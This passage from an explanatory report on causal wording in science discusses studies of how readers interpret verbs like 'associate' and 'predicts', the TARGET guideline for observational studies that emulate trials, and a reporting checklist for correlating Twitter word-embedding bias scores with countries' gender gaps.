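Only nine of the abstracts used "cause" as the main linking word, while 46% used "associate" or a related form. But 26 of the 47 reviewers who rated "associate" by itself thought it implied at least some causation. They may have had reason to. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in a comparison group of 105 randomised trials, so a reader can't tell a study's design from that word.

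About a third of the abstracts recommended some action. In 44% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did. Of the articles that the reviewers read in full, a quarter warned against causal conclusions, but only 4% presented a formal causal model.

These ratings are subjective. Two reviewers working separately gave an abstract the same score only 35% of the time, and random scores in the same overall proportions would have matched about 28% of the time. Many of the reviewers were also especially interested in causal inference. Still, their disagreement shows that even trained readers with detailed guidance often differ on how causal a sentence is.

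Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, ran an experiment on the effect of wording. They wrote abstracts for two invented studies, one linking early scientific reasoning to college attendance, the other linking third-grade reading to later test scores. Each abstract had a causal version and a version that used words such as "predicts" instead of "causes". Both versions described the same data and analysis and ended with the same policy recommendation. The 142 participants, mostly psychologists and psychology students, read one abstract of each kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

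| Average rating | "Predicts" | "Causes" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the design and analysis | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Support for the policy recommendation | 2.24 | 2.07 |

The difference in quality ratings is about half a standard deviation and appeared in every version of the analysis. The difference is partly reasonable, because controlling for a few background variables works less well for estimating an effect than for making a prediction. The policy ratings are more troubling, because the recommendation to improve early teaching needs a causal link in both versions. The cautious wording should have made readers notice that the study hadn't established one, but it didn't lower their support for the policy. It may have raised support slightly, though that increase was statistically significant only in the full sample.

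Many participants may not have noticed the caution. When asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language, 53 answered "both". The original plan was to exclude everyone who got this question wrong. Among the 55 people left after this and other exclusions, the effect on quality ratings was larger, at 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment changed verbs rather than adding a disclaimer, and its participants were specialists, so it doesn't show how journalists or officials would read a study of gender gaps.

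Claims can also become stronger when other people repeat them. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. In 27% of the guideline statements, the causal wording jumped in strength or did not match the original study. The most common linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines.

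Choosing a weaker verb is therefore not enough. It would probably help more to put the main alternative explanation in the same sentence as the result, for example "Countries with more women in parliament have political language that lies closer to female words, perhaps because people there write about the women in office." Anyone quoting the sentence would then have to remove the alternative deliberately. Neither Haber and colleagues nor Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues tested whether this helps.

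### The TARGET guideline

Besides the choice of verbs, reporting guidelines cover what a causal study has to disclose. JAMA published one such guideline, TARGET, on September 3, 2025, according to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*. It is for observational studies that imitate a randomised trial. Researchers describe the trial they would run if they could, called the target trial, then explain how they reproduced each part of it with existing data.

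*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues) sets out a 21-item reporting guideline. Researchers have to state the causal question and the assumptions needed to answer it, justify their choice of confounders, and report how much the results change under other assumptions. The abstract has to make clear that nobody assigned the treatments at random. The guideline advises against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers might mistake the study for a real trial.

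TARGET covers studies that emulate trials randomising individuals, so it doesn't formally apply to comparisons of countries. Trying to apply some of its headings to the Twitter data is still useful. The last column of the table describes an invented study that would fit those headings better.

| Heading | Twitter comparison of countries | Study of textbook reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Countries with enough English tweets | Countries that still used stereotyped textbooks in 2000 |
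| Treatments | Unclear, since many actions could move government words toward female words | Replace the textbooks or keep them |
| Start of follow-up | None | The year of the reform, and the same year in comparison countries |
| Outcome | 18 statistics, some of them older than the tweets | Women's share of STEM graduates 15 years later |
| Confounders | No adjustment | Income, women's seats and earlier trends in girls' education, because each could prompt a reform and affect the outcome |

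The textbook study could still go wrong if, for example, the government started a scholarship scheme for girls in the same year it replaced the textbooks, and the researcher would have to check for this. But the study has a definite treatment, and the language changes before the outcome. Cashin and colleagues intend the guideline to make reports complete, not to grade studies, so a report could satisfy all 21 items and still rest on an implausible assumption.

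### A reporting list

A study that correlates bias scores with gender gaps needs a shorter list. Each item below includes what it would mean for the correlation between government words and the overall gender gap index.

- The question: whether the study describes, forecasts or estimates an effect, and, for an effect, which change in language it has in mind. The Twitter studies describe.
- The unit: what each data point stands for. Here it is a country, so the result doesn't show that people who write in a certain way also vote in a certain way.
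- The population: whose language and whose outcomes the data cover. The tweets come from people who wrote in English on Twitter in 2018, and the index covers everyone in their countries.
- The causal diagram: the arrows the researchers consider plausible, which here should include one from the gap to language.
- The controls and the reasons for them: whether each is a confounder in the diagram, and whether its measurement came before the text. Guidance from 47 editors of respiratory, sleep and critical care journals, which *Watch your language* describes, warns that choosing controls by their p-values isn't adequate. Friedman and colleagues used no controls.
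- The number of tests: every theme, statistic, word list and embedding program the researchers tried. The 2019 country table alone has 162 combinations of a theme and a statistic.
- Sensitivity to hidden confounders: how strong they would have to be to remove the link. Here the robustness value is about 47%.
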